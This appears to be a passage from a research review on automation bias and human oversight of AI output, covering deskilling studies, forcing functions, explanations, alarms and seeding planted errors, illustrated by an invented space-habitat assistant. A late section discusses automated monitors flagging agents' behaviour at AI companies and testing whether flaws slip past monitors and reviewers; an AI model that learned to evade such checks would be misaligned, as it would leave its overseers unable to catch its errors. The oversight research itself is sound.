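| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
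| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged about 33%. This suggests that people can use an assistant without learning less, but the participants chose how to use it. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix their code may have been struggling already, and the two people who scored 86% may have been more curious. An experimenter would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using AI to find out whether the way they use it affects learning.

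People without AI scored higher than the AI group at every level of coding experience, and more than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so inexperience with coding doesn't explain the gap. All the participants were new to Trio, however, much as a crew of six would be new to some of its equipment.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. Someone who learned little in the first half hour might catch up over several weeks, or might keep delegating and fall further behind. The assistant was also a chat window that responded only when prompted, and Anthropic expects the effect to be larger with agents such as its own Claude Code, which do more of the work without being asked.

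*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in repeated experiments, people perform better with AI but the same or worse without it afterwards, depending on how they interact with it. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Controlled experiments are too small to show that, and records of AI use cover many people but don't measure what they have learned.

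In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the last round. Some may have asked because they found the puzzles hard, so the help may not have caused their worse performance.

Good work done with AI doesn't show a supervisor who has learned. Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that people who use AI in place of practice can produce the same output with it as people who use it to support their practice. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that prohibit AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns were consistent with qualifying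 rounds admitting people who had practised and excluding those who had used AI instead. Because the study was observational, it can't rule out that more committed programmers both practised more and qualified more often.

The skills people fail to acquire affect how many errors they catch. In the experiment with planted defects, programming skill helped people fix the silent defects, but experience with AI agents didn't noticeably help. A person who spends a year delegating code to an agent may therefore get much better at using it without getting better at noticing when it is wrong.

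### Five months with a small crew

None of these studies tracked how well a crew detected AI errors over a mission of many months. The crews who tried Daphne-AT in NASA's habitat stayed for only 45 days.

*135 Days in Isolation and Confinement* describes HUBES, a simulation in which three men spent 135 days in a Moscow simulator of the Russian space station Mir. The organisers modelled the length, workload and communications on a real flight. HUBES lasted almost as long as the invented habitat's run of good summaries, so a similar simulation could show whether a crew's checking declines over that time.

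The psychologists Sauer, Hockey and Wastell used the confinement to study how people operate a simulated cabin-air system. Operating a system keeps the skill in use, so such a study is a better guide to crews who keep doing the work than to crews who hand it to an assistant. With three people, it would also be hard to separate the effects of isolation from individual differences.

Aviation has been handing skilled work to machines for longer, and in their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying. But catching an automated system's error mainly requires noticing that something doesn't fit, such as the aircraft not being where the display shows it. A pilot could lose that ability while keeping her manual skill, or the reverse. A crew that tested only whether its members could still run the scrubber by hand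 might therefore miss a decline in their ability to tell when the assistant was wrong.

How often a crew should practise depends on how quickly each skill fades. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew member can recognise 80% of faults at launch, and that without practice this figure shrinks by a tenth every month. After five months she would recognise only 47%. If each practice session fully restored the skill, practising every two months would keep her at about 65% or better. If the figure shrank by only a fiftieth each month, she would still recognise 72% after five months without practice, so the crew could spend the time on something else. None of these studies measured such a rate for catching AI errors.

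Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. This is a sensible precaution, but people may not keep to it. In two pilot studies for the Trio experiment, Shen and Tamkin told some participants to work without AI, but about 35% of them in the first pilot and 25% in the second used it anyway. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

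The Polish doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. One possible reason is that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually gets no sign of it that day, so she can do hundreds of unaided colonoscopies without learning what she missed. A crew practising on recorded faults could check its answers against the known faults immediately.

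## Which designs and working practices help people notice errors?

Practice can keep a crew member able to recognise a failing scrubber, but she also has to look for it on an ordinary morning when the AI's summary reads well. Designers have tried to get people to look by changing what the screen shows and when, and employers by changing who checks and who is accountable for the result. The best-supported measures make people form their own view first or make wrong outputs easy to spot at a glance. Even these usually prevent only part of the harm from wrong advice, and they take extra time or reduce the benefit of good advice.

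### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An operator who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has a reason to investigate when the two disagree. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may start from it and never consider another. Medicine and aviation have long used similar methods, such as checklists and a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes these "cognitive forcing functions" as ways to interrupt a quick judgement and make a person reason.

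Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement, with reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second highest. This resembles the habitat's error, because the list looked fine apart from the missing item.

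In the explanation designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. Depending on the forcing design, they answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

| Design | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
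| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing designs together more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but they recovered only a little under half of the accuracy people had lost by having the AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that having people answer before seeing the AI's answer works better than making them wait 30 seconds for it.

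Forcing also seems to have made people less accurate when the AI was right, presumably because they rejected more good advice. A gain of 19 percentage points on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 1, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen by roughly 5 points.

That drawback matters more as the AI improves. If an assistant made 5 errors in 1,000 outputs and the same rates applied, people would catch about one more error and get about 50 more good outputs wrong. They would probably reject less advice from a better AI, but the measure still makes most sense where missing an error is far worse than doubting a correct output. The habitat's air supply is such a case, since checking a correct output unnecessarily takes a few minutes with a plot.

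The evidence that people dislike forcing functions is weaker than researchers often suggest. When asked whether they would like to use the system frequently, people gave the forcing designs 3.6 out of 5 on average and the explanation designs 3.8, not a significant difference. Trust didn't differ significantly either, though people found the forcing designs more complex. The claim that people least like the designs that help them most rests on correlations. People who liked or trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong, but that could mean that people who follow an AI without much thought enjoy using it.

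Still, people will probably be somewhat reluctant to answer first. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took about 15 minutes, but a crew member who has to answer first every morning for five months might start entering anything that gets her past the screen.

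Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that forcing may make automation bias worse in some settings.

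Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. When the answer also had to include the best replacement, only the first group improved significantly. Motivation may therefore matter less for noticing a wrong suggestion than for working out the right one. If so, a forcing function suits a crew member who only has to raise a doubt and can pass the problem to an engineer.

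Answering first best protects people from the AI's errors when they are confident in their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had answered first and the AI then disagreed. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. Confidence therefore helps only if people are more confident when they are correct, which was mostly not true of the programmers in the planted-defect experiment.

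### Explanations and the cost of checking

An explanation should let the operator see where the AI's reasoning went wrong. In practice, people often take it as a reason to agree.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Some people saw its answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

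AI advice made people more accurate, but adding an explanation did not measurably improve on that. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its top answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, the explanation raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled. On book reviews, however, people who saw the explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to spot, which may have taught them to be careful.

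The team also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because they could doubt an answer to a logic question without knowing the right one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If reading the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may as well trust the AI. A simple condition expresses the idea. A check is worthwhile when

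p × q × h > c,

where p is the chance of an error, q the chance that the check would reveal it, h the harm it would do and c the cost of checking. With one error in 200 summaries, a ten-minute check that always finds it pays only if the error costs more than about 33 hours of work. If a better display cuts the check to 15 seconds, it pays for any error that costs more than 50 minutes.

In one experiment, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether the route crossed a wall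 was much easier than solving these mazes alone.

The same route written out as "left, up, right" and so on was no better than no explanation. It contained the same information, but people had to trace each step themselves. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

In the most obvious version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed the AI's wrong answers. But software that can detect the illegal part of a route and colour it could also reject the answer without a person's help. Nobody has written a check like that for a silent error. The ordinary drawn route is a better model for the habitat because the person still has to spot the problem.

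This may explain why some other explanations do little to reduce overreliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on overreliance. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online volunteers 76%. Highlighting shows which words the AI treated as important but, unlike a crossed wall, doesn't show that a conclusion is wrong.

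*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations that people had to complete themselves. It studied 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and 210 correcting short texts, and found that partial explanations reduced overreliance. However, *AI Watchdog* reports that partial solutions worked less well than complete ones. Designers therefore have to choose between making people work harder and making the check easier, and the easier check may be better when the full evidence fits on a screen.

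The format of an explanation affects experts too. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, perhaps because a list can offer something plausible for almost any scan.

### Confidence scores, warnings and alarms

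A confidence score can direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an assistant makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, and 7 of them are among the 100 outputs it is least sure of. An operator who carefully checks only those 100 could find 7 errors with a tenth of the checking. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, she would find about one.

The other three errors would pass unchecked, and the confidence display may make that more likely. Bansal and colleagues analysed a sample of comments in which 90 people mentioned using the AI's confidence. About a quarter of them described a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they distrusted the AI. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 85%. The habitat's assistant would probably have reported high confidence in "atmosphere normal", because today's reading was close to yesterday's.

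A score from outside the assistant is more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) follows up the team's earlier trial of doctors given partly wrong advice. In the new study, 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, judged six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The experimenters averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

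The physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all the gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. This is one of the better-supported results for any measure, because the trial was randomised and used trained professionals and a fairly recent model. But the trial combined two cues, so it can't show which one helped. A green light could also make a wrong recommendation more convincing if all three rating models missed the same error. In the habitat, for example, three models given only the last two days of readings would all miss the climb.

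General warnings are easier to add but don't show people where to look. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute tested them in a medical setting. In one experiment, they gave people either the AI's error rate or the equivalent accuracy. Emphasising the risk of error worked better, even though "wrong 10% of the time" and "right 90% of the time" mean the same thing. A notice on the habitat's summary should therefore give the error rate, if anyone has measured it, though the notice would look the same on the day the scrubber started to fail.

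An alarm shows people where to look, but each time the crew member stops work, opens a plot and finds nothing, she has a little more reason to ignore the next one. This is called alarm fatigue, and it is partly a sensible response. The rarer a fault is, the fewer false alarms people can tolerate. When the habitat's assistant flagged every suspicious trend, only about one flag in 11 pointed to a real fault. For half of them to be real, the share of ordinary days with a false alarm would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%, the same as the fault rate.

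False alarms are a main reason software developers ignore or abandon tools that scan code for defects (Liu and Gao, 2026, *Trusting the Tool*). Adding more alarms can therefore lower the share of defects that developers catch, even if each alarm would help on its own.

### Links to the source data

Many AI systems now attach a reference to each claim, so that an operator can open the document or reading behind it. This should make checking easier, because the operator doesn't have to search for the source. Direct experiments on whether such links help people catch more errors seem to be lacking, and the closest evidence is mixed. The route drawn on a maze helped because people saw it without having to do anything. In AutoCAMS, where people had to click to see each reading, they made most of the necessary checks but skipped some of the laborious ones.

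A link also has to lead to evidence that could expose an error. If "atmosphere normal" linked to today's and yesterday's carbon dioxide readings, the crew member would see two similar numbers and feel reassured, even if the statement was wrong. If the assistant leaves something out, there is no link for the crew member to follow.

A second AI could follow the links instead. Liu and Gao tested language models that looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely reported that the code contained a necessary safety check lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, often because the model searched for the check and found it. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help.

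In one experiment, a separate step compared each note with the code and then showed the AI model which notes were false. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model's gain was smaller and not significant. The experiment tested AI models, not people, but it suggests that an AI checker should get the carbon dioxide record without the sentence "atmosphere normal", which it might otherwise accept.

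### A second person, and someone to answer to

If two people each miss 60% of errors independently, both miss only 36%, so adding a second person raises the catch rate from 40% to 64%. Two people who look at the same screen and talk to each other are not independent, so they may catch fewer.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automated aid failed to report and to follow its wrong directions when other information contradicted them. Each person may have assumed that their partner was checking. Similarly, in Le and Kunz's experiments, complacent people were less willing to check work they shared with a team. A parallel study found that automation bias persisted in crews of professional pilots.

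A second check is more likely to help if the second person works from the original data and writes down an answer before hearing the first person's. That takes roughly twice as long as a single check, and it still fails when both people have the same bad data or the same gap in their knowledge.

In the same study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, plausibly because a trained person can verify wrong advice but has no cue about when or where to look when an alert is missing. Such training would help more with the assistant's proposal to postpone the scrubber's service than with the missing line in the summary. There is better evidence for letting people experience the system's failures during training, as some AutoCAMS students did, though that evidence also mainly concerns wrong advice.

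Making people accountable takes little effort, but results vary. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. In an experiment with professional pilots in airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998, *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*) found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the experiment, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

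The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A manager who asks "did you check the carbon dioxide?" could therefore get a sincere yes from someone who didn't. Accountability probably works best when people are responsible for a specific result, such as whether the carbon dioxide trend is right, and have the time and data to get it right.

One test gives little support for protecting checkers from interruptions as a way to help them notice errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, interruptions had no significant effect on omission or commission errors when the prescribing software gave wrong advice. The commission error rate was 9.7 percentage points lower among interrupted people, but this difference could be due to chance. Fewer interruptions may still make the work faster and more pleasant.

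### Taking the task back for a while

An operator who briefly does an automated job by hand has to look at every input again. This can refresh her sense of what is normal and break the habit of not looking. In Parasuraman and Mouloua's 1996 experiment, people who did ten minutes of manual work after a long automated stretch caught more failures once the automation resumed.

An operator working by hand loses the machine's help. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid responded correctly to 89% of events when the aid was working, compared with 84% for people without one. Manual periods should therefore come when work is quiet and a mistake would do little damage. Repeating the 1996 schedule all day would also mean spending ten minutes in every 50 on work the machine could do.

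Much less frequent manual work might be enough for slow tasks, but the 1996 experiment lasted only a couple of hours, too short to test this. Manual work will probably also help more if people find out what they missed, which the Polish endoscopists usually couldn't.

The habitat crew could have that feedback. Once a week, the crew member on duty would write the atmosphere part of the summary from the readings without seeing the assistant's version, then compare the two. If they disagreed, she or the assistant had made a mistake, and someone could check the data to find out which. Writing the full summary once a week would take 40 minutes, an average of under six minutes a day, and the atmosphere part alone would take less. An error that begins the day after a comparison could still last nearly a week.

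### Redesigning the carbon dioxide summary

The crew now spends two minutes a day proofreading a page that once took forty minutes to write. A better design would keep most of that time saving but have the crew spend a few minutes checking the parts where an error could kill someone. The times below are estimates for the invented habitat.

The first change is to plot the dozen most important readings beside the text, each over the past four weeks and with its alarm limit marked. After two weeks, the failing scrubber has raised carbon dioxide by 1,400 parts per million, more than four times the ordinary swings. Like the route on the maze, the plot lets the crew member see without clicking that "atmosphere normal" looks wrong, but a plot of only the past 24 hours would not. Looking over all twelve plots takes about a minute. The crew member may still glance at the right plot without taking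 it in, as some AutoCAMS students did with their readings.

The second change is an alarm that doesn't use the AI. A few lines of ordinary software can compare the average carbon dioxide concentration over the past seven days with the average over the seven days before, and sound an alarm if the average has risen by more than 500 parts per million. If the concentration climbs by 100 parts per million a day, this alarm would sound on about the ninth day, and the existing alarm, set at 6,000, would sound on the thirtieth.

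The threshold of 500 is a compromise. Suppose that daily averages vary randomly around their usual level with a standard deviation of 300. An average of seven days then has a standard deviation of 300/√7, or about 113, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 160. A threshold of 500 is therefore a little over three standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed on roughly one day in 1,000. With similar alarms on five life-critical values, the crew could expect about one false alarm in 200 days. With alarms on all 400 sensors, it would have one every two or three days and might soon ignore them. (A week of unusually hard exercise could cause extra false alarms, because the days would no longer vary independently.)

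In normal weeks this alarm takes no crew time, and a false alarm might take 15 minutes to investigate. But it is less dependable for slower failures. If carbon dioxide climbs by 50 a day, the two averages settle about 350 apart, so the alarm sounds only when random variation adds another 150. That happens on roughly one day in six, so the new alarm would probably sound well before the old one does on day 60, but the crew couldn't predict when. At 20 a day, the averages differ by only about 140, and the new alarm might not sound for months. The plot may help then, because the rise over four weeks would be 560, nearly twice the ordinary swings. A sensor that has drifted low would make both the plot and the alarm unreliable. The alarm should therefore have its own sensor, and someone could check both sensors against a handheld meter once a week.

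For the five life-critical values only, the crew member would also mark each plot as rising, steady or falling over the past two weeks before the text appears. The question has to be about the trend because, if asked for today's level, she could correctly enter 4,400, see that it was below 6,000 and repeat the assistant's mistake. If she marks carbon dioxide as rising and the summary calls the atmosphere normal, the screen would show the two side by side and hold back any proposal to postpone the scrubber's service until someone had resolved the difference.

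At 20 seconds each, the five values take nearly two minutes a day. Doing the same for all 400 readings would take more than two hours, and she would have a strong reason to click through them without thinking. Even with five, she may start marking "steady" automatically after months in which that answer was almost always right. Seeded errors, which are faults someone adds to the work on purpose, could show whether that has happened.

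A controller on Earth can check the readings separately without using crew time. Hourly readings of five values are 120 numbers a day, which use less bandwidth than a page of text. The controller would mark the same five trends before opening the summary. Even with the signal delay near Mars, this is fast enough to catch a slow rise in a reading, but not a sudden leak. If both readers rely on the same faulty sensor, they will reach the same wrong answer.

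The crew would not check low-stakes work, such as the sock count or the draft of the weekly newsletter, which would leave them more attention for checking the air. Some wrong counts and clumsy sentences will get through, but that is acceptable if the worst result is as minor as a shortage of socks.

Deciding what counts as low-stakes is harder. Spare scrubber cartridges are on the same stock list as the socks, and for five months nobody needs one. If the assistant overstates how many there are, the crew may find out only when the scrubber is failing and the locker is empty. The daily routine would take about five minutes, so someone has time to count the cartridges by hand once a month.

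## How can an organisation tell whether its human checks still work?

If the habitat's crew member gets into the habit of marking every trend "steady", the log will still show five completed checks a day. An office that logs people's approvals of an AI system's work has the same problem. To judge a check, an organisation needs to know how many errors get past it and how many the checkers add.

### How many errors get through

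The number of errors that reach use depends on three things:

errors that pass = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose an AI system fills in 1,000 customer records a week and gets 2% of them wrong, or 20 a week. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors and miss 4. The company then buys a better system that gets 0.5% wrong, or 5 a week. The reviewers now see errors so rarely that their catch rate drops to 30%, and they miss an average of 3.5 a week.

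The reviewers now catch a much smaller share of errors, but the finished records are slightly more accurate. The new system would leave more errors than the old one only if the catch rate fell below 20%. At that rate, 4 of the new system's 5 errors would remain, as many as the old system left. A falling catch rate is therefore not in itself a reason to return to the old system. Still, the new system made only a quarter as many errors, and the finished records contained just an eighth fewer.

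A manager can't see any of this from the errors that reviewers report. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses the same formula to analyse overloaded review and points out that institutions observe only the errors their reviewers detect. In the example, reported errors fall from 16 a week to 1.5, and the manager would probably credit the new system. But reviewers would also report 1.5 errors a week if the new system were no better than the old one and they caught only 7.5% of its errors, letting 18.5 a week through.

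### Errors that reviewers add

Reviewers sometimes change a record that was right. Suppose they do this to 0.5% of correct records.

| Errors per week | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 20 | 5 |
| Removed by reviewers | 16 | 1.5 |
| Added by reviewers | about 5 | about 5 |
| After review | about 9 | about 8.5 |

Reviewing the old system's output more than halves the errors, but reviewing the better system's output raises them from 5 to about 8.5. The reviewers spoil the same share of correct records in both cases, but the better system makes far fewer errors for them to remove. At a 30% catch rate, reviewing its output reduces errors only if they spoil fewer than about one correct record in 660.

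Real reviewers may object to correct work more often than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. At those rates, reviewers of the better system would rightly question about 2 records a week and wrongly question about 100.

Reviewers may also disagree with an output without acting on it. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often seemed to recognise a problem without changing anything. Reviewers also have to act in time. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.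 OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

### When one error outweighs the rest

A misspelt street and a wrong bank account count equally in these figures. Suppose an ordinary error takes an hour to put right. Over 20 weeks, reviewers of the better system remove 30 errors and add about 100, which creates about 70 hours of extra work. But if one of the 30 was a grave error that would have taken 500 hours to put right, the reviewers saved 529 hours and added about 100. Reading 20,000 records at 30 seconds each took them about 167 hours, so the review was still worth doing.

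The conclusion would reverse again if one of the 100 wrong changes were equally serious. Because one event can change the conclusion, 20 weeks of experience isn't enough to decide. The company has to estimate separately how often serious errors occur, how often reviewers catch them and how often reviewers cause them.

Reviewers' average catch rate can look good even when they miss most of the serious errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of AI that classifies bone marrow cells. It might do well overall but fail on a variant most common in high-grade disease, where a correct answer matters most. Reviewers could similarly catch most misspelt names but few missing allergies.

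*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track what kind of human review each output received, what defects were later found in it, how severe they were and how long they took to find. These records would help an organisation compare kinds of review, but they would omit any defect that nobody finds.

### How airports plant errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by seeding errors. Many airports do something similar with threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to typically 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags that a screener sees. If she suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. If it was, she inspects the same bag again without the false item; otherwise, staff examine the bag.

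*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the projected items were also more likely to find the real ones, so the projections measure something relevant to real detection.

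However, screeners found a smaller share of the real items than of the false ones. A screener who finds 90% of the projections probably won't find 90% of real threats. Some projections look artificial, such as when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on 600 images and found that poor alignment, which affected about one image in six, made threats easier to spot. They estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so artificial-looking images are a modest problem.

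It is less clear whether projection makes screeners better at finding real threats. It should help, because it makes targets less rare and gives screeners regular feedback. Detection of the false items did rise over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this came from skill and how much from familiarity with the stored images. They also had no comparison group working without projection.

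If every threat a screener sees is a projected image, she may learn to assume that a bag is safe once the system tells her it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests with real items. An office could tell its reviewers about real errors that they or others have found, so that they don't come to see every error as a test.

Other fields use related tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. When they wrote, they knew of no published test of this kind on the human reviewers.

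Planting flaws only in the work that people review would overstate how many flaws the checks catch, because even a perfect reviewer can't catch a flaw in a record she never sees. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering.

### Seeding an office's records safely

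The company with 1,000 records a week could adapt the airport's method. Its software would pick a record, save the original, change one field and log the change where reviewers can't see it. After the reviewer decided, the software would restore the original and show her whether she had caught the planted error. She would then review the restored record as usual, because it might also contain a real error.

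The main danger is that a planted error gets into use. The company should release a batch only when the software has confirmed that the original was restored in place of every planted error in its log. In the habitat, the crew should plant errors only in a copy of the summary, never in a live alarm or a command to equipment, and mission control should have the real readings throughout.

Which errors the company plants matters as much as how it plants them. It could copy mistakes the AI has made before, including omissions, and make sure some are serious. Planting only misspelt names would not show how well people find other kinds of error.

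Even then, the result will be uncertain. Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, or 30%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%. With the better system, about 2.8 to 4.1 errors would get through each week, not counting any the reviewers add. The company can't quite rule out a catch rate below 20%, and at such a rate the old system would have left fewer errors. If reviewers caught 60 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%.

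A small crew can't get figures like these. If the habitat's crew plants one error a fortnight for five months and catches 3 out of 10, the interval for its catch rate runs from about 11% to 60%. Mission planners would have to combine results from several crews, or run most of the tests before launch.

Scores for individual people need many tests as well. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener were enough to compare screeners roughly, as long as the false items were reasonably hard to find. They recommend a more reliable measure when the result has consequences for someone, which required more than 200 projections on average at this airport. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, advises companies to plant errors periodically and share the results anonymously with the whole team. This suits an office where each reviewer sees only a few planted errors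 a month.

### How often to plant them

Planting all 50 errors in one week would be quicker but would change the behaviour the company wants to measure. The number of wrong records would rise from 5 to 55, or about one in every 18 records. Because of the prevalence effect, reviewers who keep finding errors will probably miss fewer of them. The company would then overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch in an ordinary week.

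Planting five errors a week would take ten weeks and still double the number of errors to find. Any planting rate changes people's expectations to some degree, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test. An organisation that wants to measure detection should plant few errors and accept a long wait. It can plant more if the aim is to keep people alert, but it should expect the benefit to fade if the planting stops.

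An audit avoids this problem. Someone checks a random sample of finished records against the original documents and counts the errors that reviewers missed. These errors are real, so the audit can also reveal kinds that nobody thought to plant. But with the better system, auditors would have to check about 10,000 records to find 50 of the AI's errors, including those that reviewers had already corrected. Most organisations could run a small audit to discover new kinds of error, and plant known kinds to estimate how many of them people catch.

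### Cheaper signs of weak review

Organisations already collect approval rates, but when errors are rare, these rates barely distinguish good reviewing from bad. Perfect reviewers of the better system would approve 99.5% of its records, and reviewers who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. The reviewers in the example approve about 99.4%, close to the perfect figure, even though they miss most errors and spoil correct records.

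Overrides, meaning cases where reviewers change the AI's output, are more useful if someone checks them. The reviewers in the example make about six or seven overrides a week, of which only one or two are right. A supervisor who only counted them might think the reviewers were being diligent. Checking each override takes little time and shows what share are wrong, though it can't reveal the errors that reviewers missed.

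Review time can show that a proper check was impossible. Naito writes that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a record takes two minutes to check properly, 1,000 records take about 33 hours. A reviewer with 20 hours a week can properly check at most 600 records a week. Naito also cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

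A long review is only weak evidence of a good one. The reviewer may be checking the wrong thing, or may have left the record open while doing something else. In AutoCAMS, the people who missed the aid's error had spent about as long on its earlier diagnoses as those who caught it.

In the programming experiment, stated confidence was almost useless for predicting missed defects. Coney suggests asking reviewers for it anyway and looking for people with high confidence and low accuracy. That could work, but the company would need seeded errors or an audit to measure their accuracy, and those results would already be a better measure than confidence.

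### When the AI does better alone

Real reviewers can also do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is usually considered small.

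The average combines tasks with very different results. When the AI was better than people at the task, people with AI did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, and so also beat the AI alone.

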